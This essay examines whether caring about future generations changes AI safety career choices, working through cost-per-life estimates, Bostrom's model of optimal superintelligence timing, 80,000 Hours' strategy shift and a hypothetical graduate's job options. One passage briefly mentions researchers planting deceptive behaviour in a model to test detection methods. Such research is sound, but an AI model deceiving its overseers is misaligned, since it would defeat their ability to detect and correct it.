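Nobody has measured the reduction in risk, so the estimate is again a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds consistent with the evidence about ours. They think the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of those worlds, which is a modest claim.

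Shulman and Thornley's argument shows that governments should spend more, but not that an altruist should choose AI. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save 5 million people worldwide, at $80,000 each. A 0.5-point reduction would lower that to $16,000, still four times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. Most of the money would go to pandemics, and at most $10 billion to AI. If AI work produced a tenth of the 0.5-point reduction, it would save a life for $4,000, the same as nets. Shulman and Thornley give a single figure for the whole set of measures, so a reader who believes AI work produces more than a tenth of the reduction can still rank it above nets.

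They also argue that longtermism is a poor basis for government policy because it would justify sacrifices that voters would reject. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have reason to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from risky technologies, or cut pensions and medical care to fund colonies deep underground.

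Shulman and Thornley think that relying on cost-benefit analysis alone would sacrifice very little safety. They argue that the best measures against AI and pandemic risks already pass a cost-benefit test, and that each measure adopted reduces the benefit of the next. In their example, safer research and better monitoring would each halve the risk from engineered pathogens. If that risk starts at 1 per cent, the first measure adopted removes 0.5 percentage points and the second only 0.25. The long-term value thesis may therefore have less effect on how a government spends the next $400 billion than on its reason for spending it.

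### How much of AI's lead is left?

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, was suspicious of the convenient conclusion that people should work on existential risk whether they care equally about all future generations or don't care about them at all. In *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, he compared causes by their benefits to people alive now.

| Cause | Rough cost of saving one human life, or the equivalent |
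|---|---|
| AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Extinction-level pandemics | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health | $4,500 |

AI comes first, but its lead over animal welfare is much too small to be meaningful, because Lifland treats estimates within a factor of 10 to 100 as approximately equal, given how uncertain the inputs are. For AI, he assumes a 10 per cent risk and that $3 billion would remove 1 per cent of that risk. For animal welfare, he assumes the work is ten times as effective as global health work, which depends on how much an animal's suffering counts against a human's. For pandemics, he started from a published estimate of about $104,000 per life and chose a figure a hundred times lower, partly because the same work would also prevent smaller outbreaks.

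Counting 10¹⁴ future lives would make preventing extinction 12,500 times as valuable as counting only the 8 billion people alive now. With a difference that large, AI work could still rank first despite errors in most of these inputs. Without those future lives, a donor who gives chickens slightly more weight, or thinks AI research is slightly less effective, should choose a different cause.

Diminishing returns could also remove AI's lead over nets. Todd, replying to Lifland, calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point saves living people more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities if it costs less than $234 billion. He thought the first point might cost only $10 billion, but the next might cost $100 billion or more. He expected the world to spend at least tens of billions over the coming decades, and guessed that an extra dollar would then do a tenth to a hundredth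 as much good as a dollar from the first billion. Someone who counted only the present generation could therefore easily prefer nets. Todd concluded that existential risk could be the top issue even if only present lives count, and that moderate concern for later generations is enough to put it first.

Lifland replied directly to Alexander's claim that the two outlooks rarely differ. Alexander had calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which would cost about $30 million to save through global health charities. He thought $30 million could probably buy a much bigger reduction in risk. Lifland found this far from obvious, because a one-in-a-million reduction at that price is already close to what some funders hoped to achieve. On Greaves and MacAskill's inputs, $30 million buys only about a third of that one-in-a-million reduction, though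 with a 5 per cent risk it buys 15 times that reduction.

Alexander answered that ordinary people don't choose causes by comparing costs per life, and won't stop to calculate when asked whether to save everyone they love or give chickens bigger cages. He also said his own concern depends on thinking human extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". Lifland replied that people who recruit others to this work should then say so. Lifland is right in Adam's case, because Adam is choosing between careers and would want to know that the ranking depends on this belief.

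### How long should advanced AI wait?

Two people can take the same job in AI safety, one to protect people alive now and the other to protect the far future, and still disagree about how fast companies should build AI. A delay might make catastrophe less likely, but old and seriously ill people could die waiting for medicine that advanced AI would have invented.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what timing would be best for existing people only. He compares superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal disease. In his simplest model, people today have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately increases life expectancy if

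(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If AI would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the danger over time. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of a failed launch by enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime. These are some of the best delays according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

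| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

This model overstates the harm of short delays. It gives everyone the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the population. With death rates close to that, and a 20 per cent initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about ten years instead of eight months. The case for speed still holds if safety research is making no progress, but for the cases in the middle of the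 table it is much weaker than the model implies.

Later versions of the model allow for impatience, better lives after AI, and risk aversion, and they treat the time before AI is ready separately from the time after. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so pausing for months or a few years at that point often does more good than pausing earlier. In many of his scenarios, speeding up development to reach that stage sooner is even worthwhile. The old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, because they have less to lose or less time to wait.

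A longtermist would accept much longer delays than someone who counts only people alive now. Suppose pausing for a year reduces the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and superintelligence would have saved all 62 million people who die that year. The pause saves 8 million living people in expectation, far fewer than the 62 million who die. But if 10¹⁴ future lives also depend on avoiding extinction, it saves another 100 billion in expectation. A one-year pause would have to reduce the risk by about 0.8 points to be justified for the present generation alone, while a longtermist using that estimate of future lives would accept it for a reduction of less than one in a million.

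In a 2022 comment on Alexander's post, MacAskill had already warned that people who learned about AI without caring about the long term might see how much it could do for them, decide that the risk was small by comparison, and want it sooner. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that developers who care only about their own survival should accept even more. Binder therefore doubted that spreading safety techniques would always reduce existential risk, presumably because a developer who felt safer might launch earlier.

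Counting only living people doesn't always favour speed, though. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on developing advanced AI because they think it would kill everyone, as they argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Bostrom's simple model, it is also best never to launch if the risk is 99 per cent and safety research makes no progress. In his 2026 essay *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he is 65. Someone his age should want AI sooner than a 20-year-old would if they agree about the risk, but he is far more worried about it than most advocates of speed.

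A critic in the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper expected people to quote it in support of accelerating AI development, although the paper makes no policy recommendation and leaves out most moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the narrow view the paper examines, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. He has not done the same analysis for future generations.

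Caring about future generations doesn't justify every pause either. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might refuse to support another when it mattered. Development could move to less careful companies or into secret military projects, or a temporary ban could become permanent. He worries less about a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead on safety, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he says current leads are only a few months long. A longtermist who would accept a ten-year delay still needs a way to get one without raising the risk.

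### Benefits that only later generations would see

A well-stocked refuge might let a few thousand people survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. That would be extremely valuable for the far future, but it would save almost nobody alive today. Shulman and Thornley think longtermism should influence governments on projects like this. Longtermists can try to persuade other citizens to care about them, and governments can then spend what citizens are willing to pay. If each American would contribute $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year, enough for extensive refuges.

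The order of other causes changes too. Ord puts the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe this century at 0.1 per cent, a hundredth of his estimate for AI. But he puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5 per cent, half the AI figure, and such a war could kill billions. Someone who counts only people alive now therefore has much more reason than someone who also counts future people to consider working on nuclear weapons instead of AI.

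Work on digital minds loses nearly all its value if only people alive now count, because the minds it is meant to protect don't exist yet. Bostrom leaves them out of his model. Preventing a bad lock-in also matters less, unless the harm begins within living people's lifetimes. MacAskill cited the danger of lock-in as another reason not to rely on the fear of dying soon.

Very long lives would partly close this gap. If AI let people alive today live for 1,400 years, a permanent dictatorship would harm them for centuries, so they would have selfish reasons to prevent it. But longer lives wouldn't strengthen the case for AI safety over bed nets, because a child saved from malaria today could also live for 1,400 years.

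MacAskill's last worry was that if AI progress slows and the danger to living people recedes, people who chose the work for their own sake or their family's would have little reason to continue. Concern for future generations would still give someone a reason to look for the next most useful way to protect them.

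## Can the thesis rank one person's career options?

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it also researched and promoted many other careers. 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that most new effort would go into helping people work on AGI. Adam could still read the older advice on global health but couldn't expect much new advice.

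80,000 Hours (2025) thought companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It judged that the risks were large, that little was being done to reduce them, and that there was a chance to influence the technology before governments settled the relevant laws and norms. It called its new strategy a bet that might not pay off. It also said that not everyone trying to do the most good should work on AI, and advised readers to consider their own situation and personal fit, meaning how well they would do a job compared with other candidates.

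Some readers objected. One commenter, Rocky, wanted a separate organisation for AI, because smaller projects couldn't quickly replace a careers service that people in many fields had trusted for years. Rocky added that if AGI was five years away, the world would also need its specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics doing their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast. 80,000 Hours replied that it had considered a second website, but had to decide how to use the staff and website it already had. It agreed that work on nuclear and biological risks remained important. Another commenter, untanglerfish, asked it to promise to return to a broader focus if AI investment or progress fell below a stated level by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said it would look for signs that the strategy was failing, but hadn't named any thresholds.

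80,000 Hours' focus on AI became stronger in 2026. Its *Half-year update* reported that it had grown to 50 staff and would publish a new career guide in May, with two added chapters on AI. In its strategy document of the same month, 80,000 Hours (2026) still described itself as cause-neutral, meaning it would change its focus if it came to think another problem was more pressing. In November, one of its podcast hosts went further in *It's still up to us in 2027*. Rodriguez (2026) asked people working on other important problems, including global health and animal welfare, to stop and apply for AI safety jobs before Christmas. She thinks 2027 could be the last year in which most people can influence the outcome. She appeals mainly to the danger to people now alive, so a reader could accept her argument without accepting the long-term value thesis.

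Five days earlier, her colleague Rob Wiblin (2026) had accepted in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that most people can't move to AI work full time, and suggested they put pressure on politicians.

### From a problem to a job

80,000 Hours judges problems by their scale, solvability and neglectedness. One can define these so that they multiply to give the good that one more person would do:

good from one more person = S × T ÷ n

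S is the good that would come from solving the problem, T is the share of the problem that doubling the workforce would solve, and n is the number of people already working on it. For example, solving a problem might save 100 million lives, and doubling its workforce of 5,000 might solve 1 per cent of it. One more person would then save about 200 lives. If the workforce were 5 million, one more person would save about 0.2. This is why 80,000 Hours stresses that only a few thousand people work on the dangers of advanced AI, compared with millions on conventional social issues.

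The thesis affects only S. Counting future generations makes preventing a catastrophe far more valuable, but it gives no information about T or n. Even an accurate product of all three would describe an average worker, not Adam.

*Benjamin Todd on the key ideas of 80,000 Hours* (Wiblin, Harris and Todd, 2020) describes a procedure for choosing a job. A person chooses a problem, works out what is holding back progress on it, lists jobs that would help, and narrows the list by personal fit. Todd complained that people paid too much attention to the published rankings, which he meant only as a source of ideas. He said it was impossible to produce a list of the best careers for everyone.

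Fit can matter a lot because a few people may achieve far more than most of their colleagues. In the conversation on varieties of longtermism, Todd told Koehler and colleagues that he worried about people who followed the rankings and became slightly better than average economists when they could have been outstanding psychologists.

Whether fit can outweigh the choice of problem depends on how much the problems differ. Suppose an outstanding worker achieves ten times as much as a typical one. If a typical worker does three times as much good in AI as in psychology, Adam should choose psychology if he would be outstanding there and typical in AI. If a typical worker does a thousand times as much good in AI, he should choose AI despite his talent for psychology. The thesis can produce gaps of that size, so someone who accepts it has less reason to choose a problem by fit. The thesis doesn't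 give them the same reason to discount fit when choosing between jobs on one problem.

### Why the size of the future can cancel out

Let V be the number of lives that depend on avoiding an AI catastrophe, and p the probability of that catastrophe. One job would remove a share a of the risk, and another would remove a share b. Their expected benefits are

V × p × a and V × p × b

V and p appear on both sides, so they cancel, and the first job is better if a is larger than b. The choice doesn't depend on whether 8 billion or 10²⁴ lives would be lost in a catastrophe, or on whether its probability is 0.1 or 10 per cent. Someone deciding between two jobs in AI safety can therefore skip most of the dispute about longtermism and ask which job would remove more of the risk.

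V also cancels when we compare work on AI with work on pandemics, if both risks threaten the same future, though their probabilities and the share of each risk that the work removes will differ. It wouldn't cancel exactly if an AI takeover and an engineered pandemic would leave different civilisations behind.

Near-term side benefits bring V back into the comparison. If the first job also does s units of near-term good and the second does t, the first is better when

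V × p × (a − b) > t − s

Side benefits, such as preventing ordinary cybercrime, can decide which job is better if the future is small, but they only break ties if it is large.

The thesis matters most when one job does nearly all its good in another way. If a career in global health saves w lives, the first AI job beats it only if V × p × a is greater than w, so the answer depends on both the size of the future and the level of risk.

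### Three jobs for Adam

Suppose Adam could become an alignment researcher, a civil servant working on AI policy, or a global health economist. These illustrative figures start from the earlier inputs of 10¹⁴ future lives and a 0.1 per cent risk of AI catastrophe.

- As a researcher, with a next candidate who would be 95 per cent as good, he removes four millionths of the risk.
- As a civil servant he has a 1 per cent chance of securing a rule that nobody else would have secured and that averts 0.1 per cent of AI catastrophes. In expectation he removes ten millionths of the risk.
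- As an economist he saves 10,000 lives in expectation, through a small chance of a major reform.

The table shows the expected number of lives saved, and what happens when one input changes.

| Change | Civil servant | Researcher | Economist | Best job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | 400,000 | 10,000 | Civil servant |
| 10¹⁸ future lives | 10 billion | 4 billion | 10,000 | Civil servant |
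| Only the 8 billion people now alive count | 80 | 32 | 10,000 | Economist |
| AI risk is 5% | 50 million | 20 million | 10,000 | Civil servant |
| Next researcher would be 80% as good | 1 million | 1.6 million | 10,000 | Researcher |
| Chance of securing the rule is 0.1% | 100,000 | 400,000 | 10,000 | Researcher |
| Research removes a hundredth as much risk | 1 million | 4,000 | 10,000 | Civil servant |
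| Both AI jobs remove a thousandth as much risk | 1,000 | 400 | 10,000 | Economist |

Changing the size of the future or the level of risk never changes which of the two AI jobs ranks higher. The civil servant does 2.5 times as much good as the researcher in each of those rows. The ranking changes when Adam's prospects in one of the jobs change, or when one kind of work turns out to be less effective.

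The size of the future determines whether economics ranks first. The civil servant ranks above the economist once about a trillion lives are at stake, which is the total over 10,000 years at 10 billion people per century. If the other inputs are right, Adam doesn't need to assume that civilisation will last a million years or spread to other galaxies to put the civil service ahead. But he does need to assume that the effects of his work will last for most of those 10,000 years.

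None of these numbers is good enough to justify choosing the civil service over research because of a factor of 2.5. Adam could learn more by testing his fit. Wiblin and colleagues recommend starting with quick tests, such as talking to people in the job, before longer ones such as trial work. They describe an academic who had thought hard about spending a sabbatical year somewhere but hadn't considered visiting for a week.

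### Does the thesis apply to Adam's decision at all?

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad argues that the far future decides few of the choices people actually face. He gives three reasons to think that a claim much like the two clauses of Greaves and MacAskill's strong longtermism rarely holds.

Thorstad calls one of them rapid diminution. As possible long-term effects get larger, their probability may fall much faster than their size grows. If an action's possible effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance that it saves more than fifty is below one in a million, and astronomical benefits add almost nothing to the expected value. Thorstad doesn't claim that every action fits such a curve, but he thinks history suggests that few actions have large, lasting effects. For example, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations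 by the mid-1950s.

Possible good and bad effects may also cancel out. A person with little evidence about an action's long-term effects should start by treating benefit and harm as about equally likely, and weak evidence should change that view only slightly. Thorstad's last reason is that people choose only among options they have thought of. Treating seventeen particular children for blindness on particular days might transform the world's future, but no donor can choose to do this without knowing which children and which days.

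Thorstad allows that the thesis may hold for NASA's asteroid survey, because extinction is lasting, astronomers can forecast impacts, and Congress had a workable project to consider. Using his lowest estimate of future lives, he puts the survey's cost at about $7 per future life saved. But his stated inputs give about $42,000, which is more than it costs to save a life with bed nets. If there were a hundred times as many future lives, the survey would cost much less per life saved than nets.

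He is more doubtful about AI. If the total risk to humanity is high, his objection from *High risk, low reward* applies, and if the risk is low, there may be few catastrophes to prevent. AI is also a large, rich industry that outsiders struggle to influence, and there is much less evidence about its dangers than about those of asteroids.

These are good reasons not to assume that the thesis covers every choice, but Adam's choice isn't typical. Longtermists picked out AI safety careers because they think the usual obstacles are weaker there, so the lack of lasting effects from most actions is only modest evidence about his. The dilemma about risk also leaves out a time of perils. Thorstad says he hasn't conclusively refuted the case for reducing existential risk. He wants longtermists to show, case by case, that the obstacles are absent or can be overcome. Adam would therefore have to defend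 the particular job he would take, because showing that AI safety is valuable in general would not show that his own work removes any risk.

Greaves and Tarsney, whose minimal longtermism does cover career choice, raise a different problem: the best opportunities may not last. In their example, the world spends $1 billion a year on existential risk, and each doubling of spending does an equal amount of good. If an extra dollar now does ten times as much good as giving it to the world's poorest people, that advantage disappears once spending reaches $10 billion a year, which could happen during Adam's career. If the extra dollar instead does 10,000 times as much good, the ideal budget is about 71 per cent of world output. Greaves and Tarsney think some longtermists put this ratio at ten or less and others at 10,000 or more.

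They also think that some ordinary-looking work greatly benefits the far future, such as the health-systems programme behind Greaves and MacAskill's pandemic figures. If Adam's third option, working as an economist, were worth $8 million of spending on that programme, those figures would make it worth about 16 million lives if the future holds 10¹⁸ lives, instead of the 10,000 in the table. Once both careers reduce the risk of extinction, assuming a larger future no longer favours AI. AI work would still be far ahead on those figures, but its lead would come from their assumptions about risk and effectiveness.

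### Measuring the wrong thing

Nobody can observe how much Adam lowers the probability of a catastrophe, so he and his employers have to rely on signs of progress, such as published papers or new laws. 80,000 Hours, which advises him, has the same difficulty. It surveyed 91 employers and found around 181 new placements it could attribute to its job board. In the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, about 21 per cent of the top candidates came from the board. These figures are good evidence that the board helps employers to hire, but they don't show that the people hired make AI safer.

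A poor measure of success can misdirect a whole field. If funders reward papers, researchers will write papers, and Adam could have a successful career without reducing any risk. Global health workers face a similar temptation, but they can run trials to check whether bed nets reduce child deaths.

He can partly avoid the problem by choosing work with testable results. For example, researchers can plant deceptive behaviour in a model and see whether his method finds it. He still has to judge whether better detection would make the world safer, but that judgement is much the same for two detection methods, so it has little effect on a choice between them. It does affect a choice between detection and policy work, and it matters most when he compares either with economics.

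### Would someone else do the job?

Replaceability can change a career's value more than the choice between two AI jobs does. If Adam's research post would otherwise stay empty, he adds 8 million lives instead of 400,000.

Employers often say they are short of people. Rodriguez reports that many AI safety organisations can't grow as fast as they need to because they can't find the right staff, and that funders have money waiting for good projects. When Koehler (2026) advertised eight posts at 80,000 Hours, she called staff capacity one of its biggest bottlenecks. The demand extends beyond researchers. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Todd said that organisations had named operations work, such as management and accounting, among their main shortages. 80,000 Hours' *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career* likewise suggests AI-related versions of jobs people already do,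 including writing, event planning and government work.

A field can be short of staff and still have little use for some applicants, because employers may leave posts empty when no applicant is good enough. Rodriguez also warns that people may apply and hear nothing, and that career advisers often see people give up once they learn how much work the change takes. Adam's chance of getting a job therefore matters as much as the job's value. If he has a 10 per cent chance of a post worth 8 million lives, applying has an expected value of 800,000 lives, and if he fails he can still become an economist a few months later.

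The usual comparison between Adam and the next candidate is also incomplete, because if he takes the job, she may take another in the same field and displace somebody there. His effect depends on who ends up outside the field and what they do instead. If the field has enough money to create posts for good people, Adam may increase the number of researchers by nearly one, but if the number of posts is fixed, he may mainly displace the weakest person who would otherwise have had one.

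The same discount applies to economics, and a comparison that discounts only one of the careers can easily give the wrong answer. The figure of 10,000 lives assumes that nobody else would have brought about the reform. If another economist would have had 95 per cent of Adam's chance of success, Adam adds only 500 lives. When only people now alive count and the AI risk is 5 per cent, the research career is worth 1,600 lives after the same discount, so it ranks ahead of economics instead of behind it.

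Crowding also lowers the value of joining a field. If each doubling of the workforce does equal good, a person who joins a field of 4,000 people does a tenth as much good as one who joined when it had 400. That reduction is not enough to put economics first in the table's opening row, but it matters more to people who think AI work has only a small advantage.

### Jobs at AI companies

The best-paid AI safety jobs may be at the companies whose products create the danger. Thorstad warns that effective altruists, who put at least $30 million into OpenAI hoping to make the industry more careful, may have helped fund a company that goes on to build dangerous systems. Longtermists on OpenAI's board lost their seats in late 2023 after objecting to how the company was run.

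Not everyone thinks safety-minded people should avoid AI companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving a major funder of AI safety work to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. According to Rodriguez, the grantmaker Claire Zabel considers influencing AI companies, from inside or outside, one of the three most useful things people can do now. Zabel thinks how employees speak up might matter more than anything else they do there.

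Trying to influence an AI company from inside can be risky, however. In the October and November entries of its *Archive* (2026), 80,000 Hours accuses OpenAI of firing three employees who were trying to make its models easier to monitor, and AI companies in general of adding clauses to stop staff from speaking out. An employee who expects to influence a company by objecting has reason to consider what would happen next.

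If a job removes 10 millionths of the risk but adds 6 millionths by speeding up dangerous work, the net reduction is 4 millionths. If it adds 12 millionths, it makes catastrophe more likely. The importance of the cause is no reason to expect the job to help.

Defenders of company jobs often say that someone else would do the harmful part anyway. This can be a good argument, but someone else might do the useful part too. If the next candidate would speed up development just as much as Adam and do 95 per cent as much safety work, Adam adds no harm and very little safety work. He can't dismiss the harm because he is replaceable and still claim the whole benefit. His case for taking the job is better if he would do safety work that the company wouldn't otherwise do, or would refuse to do something that the next candidate would accept.

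80,000 Hours itself counts work at AI companies among the roles where people could do a lot of accidental harm, and says people in such roles need to keep checking that they are having a positive effect. That seems right, but someone whose salary, friendships and reputation depend on the company may find it hard to check honestly.

### If everyone followed the same ranking

A single ranking would send everyone to the same job, which would be a mistake even if the ranking were correct for the next person. Each additional person in an area adds less value as it fills up, and people differ in what they do well. Suppose Adam would do 10 units of good in research and 8 in policy, while another graduate, Beth, would do 9 in research and 3 in policy. Both would do more good in research. But if there is one post of each kind, they would achieve 13 units in total with Adam in research and Beth in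 policy, and 17 the other way round. Adam should therefore take the policy job, even though research is his own best option.

This supports Rocky's worry about careers advice. An adviser who promotes only AI might persuade someone to leave a field where they are unusually effective and hard to replace. 80,000 Hours answered that it was deciding where its own next efforts would do the most good, and other organisations already advise people on animal welfare and other causes. That reply is reasonable if those organisations can reach the people 80,000 Hours no longer serves.

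People don't have to be spread equally across problems. If the thesis is true and AI work is still neglected, many more people should probably move into it, even though some should stay where they are. In his interview with Qureshi, Todd said that some problems, such as power concentration and engineered pandemics, need different skills from alignment research. He also said that people who want to focus on global health should think about how AI could help them. The economist's option may therefore have some value for the transition to advanced AI, even if Adam doesn't change fields.

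### Training for a future that may come too soon

A graduate who spends five years training may miss the period when he could have made a difference. Rodriguez cites Zabel's calculation for someone who expects to have only a year. If changing careers takes three months, nine useful months remain, and waiting another month loses more than a tenth of them.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes the year when AI will outperform people at most tasks. In May 2026, Todd set out three scenarios for this, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He said not everyone needs to plan for the earliest date. A senior official can use her influence now, while a new graduate has little influence yet and might gain much more by waiting.

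Suppose Adam could start immediately and do 1 unit of good a year, or train for five years and then do 5 units a year. He keeps working until AI makes his contribution irrelevant.

| Time left | Start now | Train first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0 |
| 3 years | 3 | 0 |
| 10 years | 10 | 25 |
| 20 years | 20 | 75 |

Training is better if more than about six years are left. If Adam gives even odds to 3 years and 20 years, starting now is worth 11.5 units and training is worth 37.5. He should train first, even though he has a 50 per cent chance of finishing too late to help.

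The result changes if work is much more valuable when time is short. Fewer people may have prepared for an early AGI, and decisions in the years before it could have larger effects. At even odds, starting now is better only if a year of work in the three-year case is worth more than about 18 times as much as a year in the 20-year case. Adam might believe that, but he would need an argument for it beyond a high chance of an early date.

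The dilemma is smaller if the job itself provides the training. When people asked whether to spend a few years at a prestigious firm before entering AI policy, Todd told Wiblin and colleagues that going straight to a leading policy think tank often seemed better, even for building skills and connections. In that job, Adam would lose less if AGI came early and would still gain experience if it came late.
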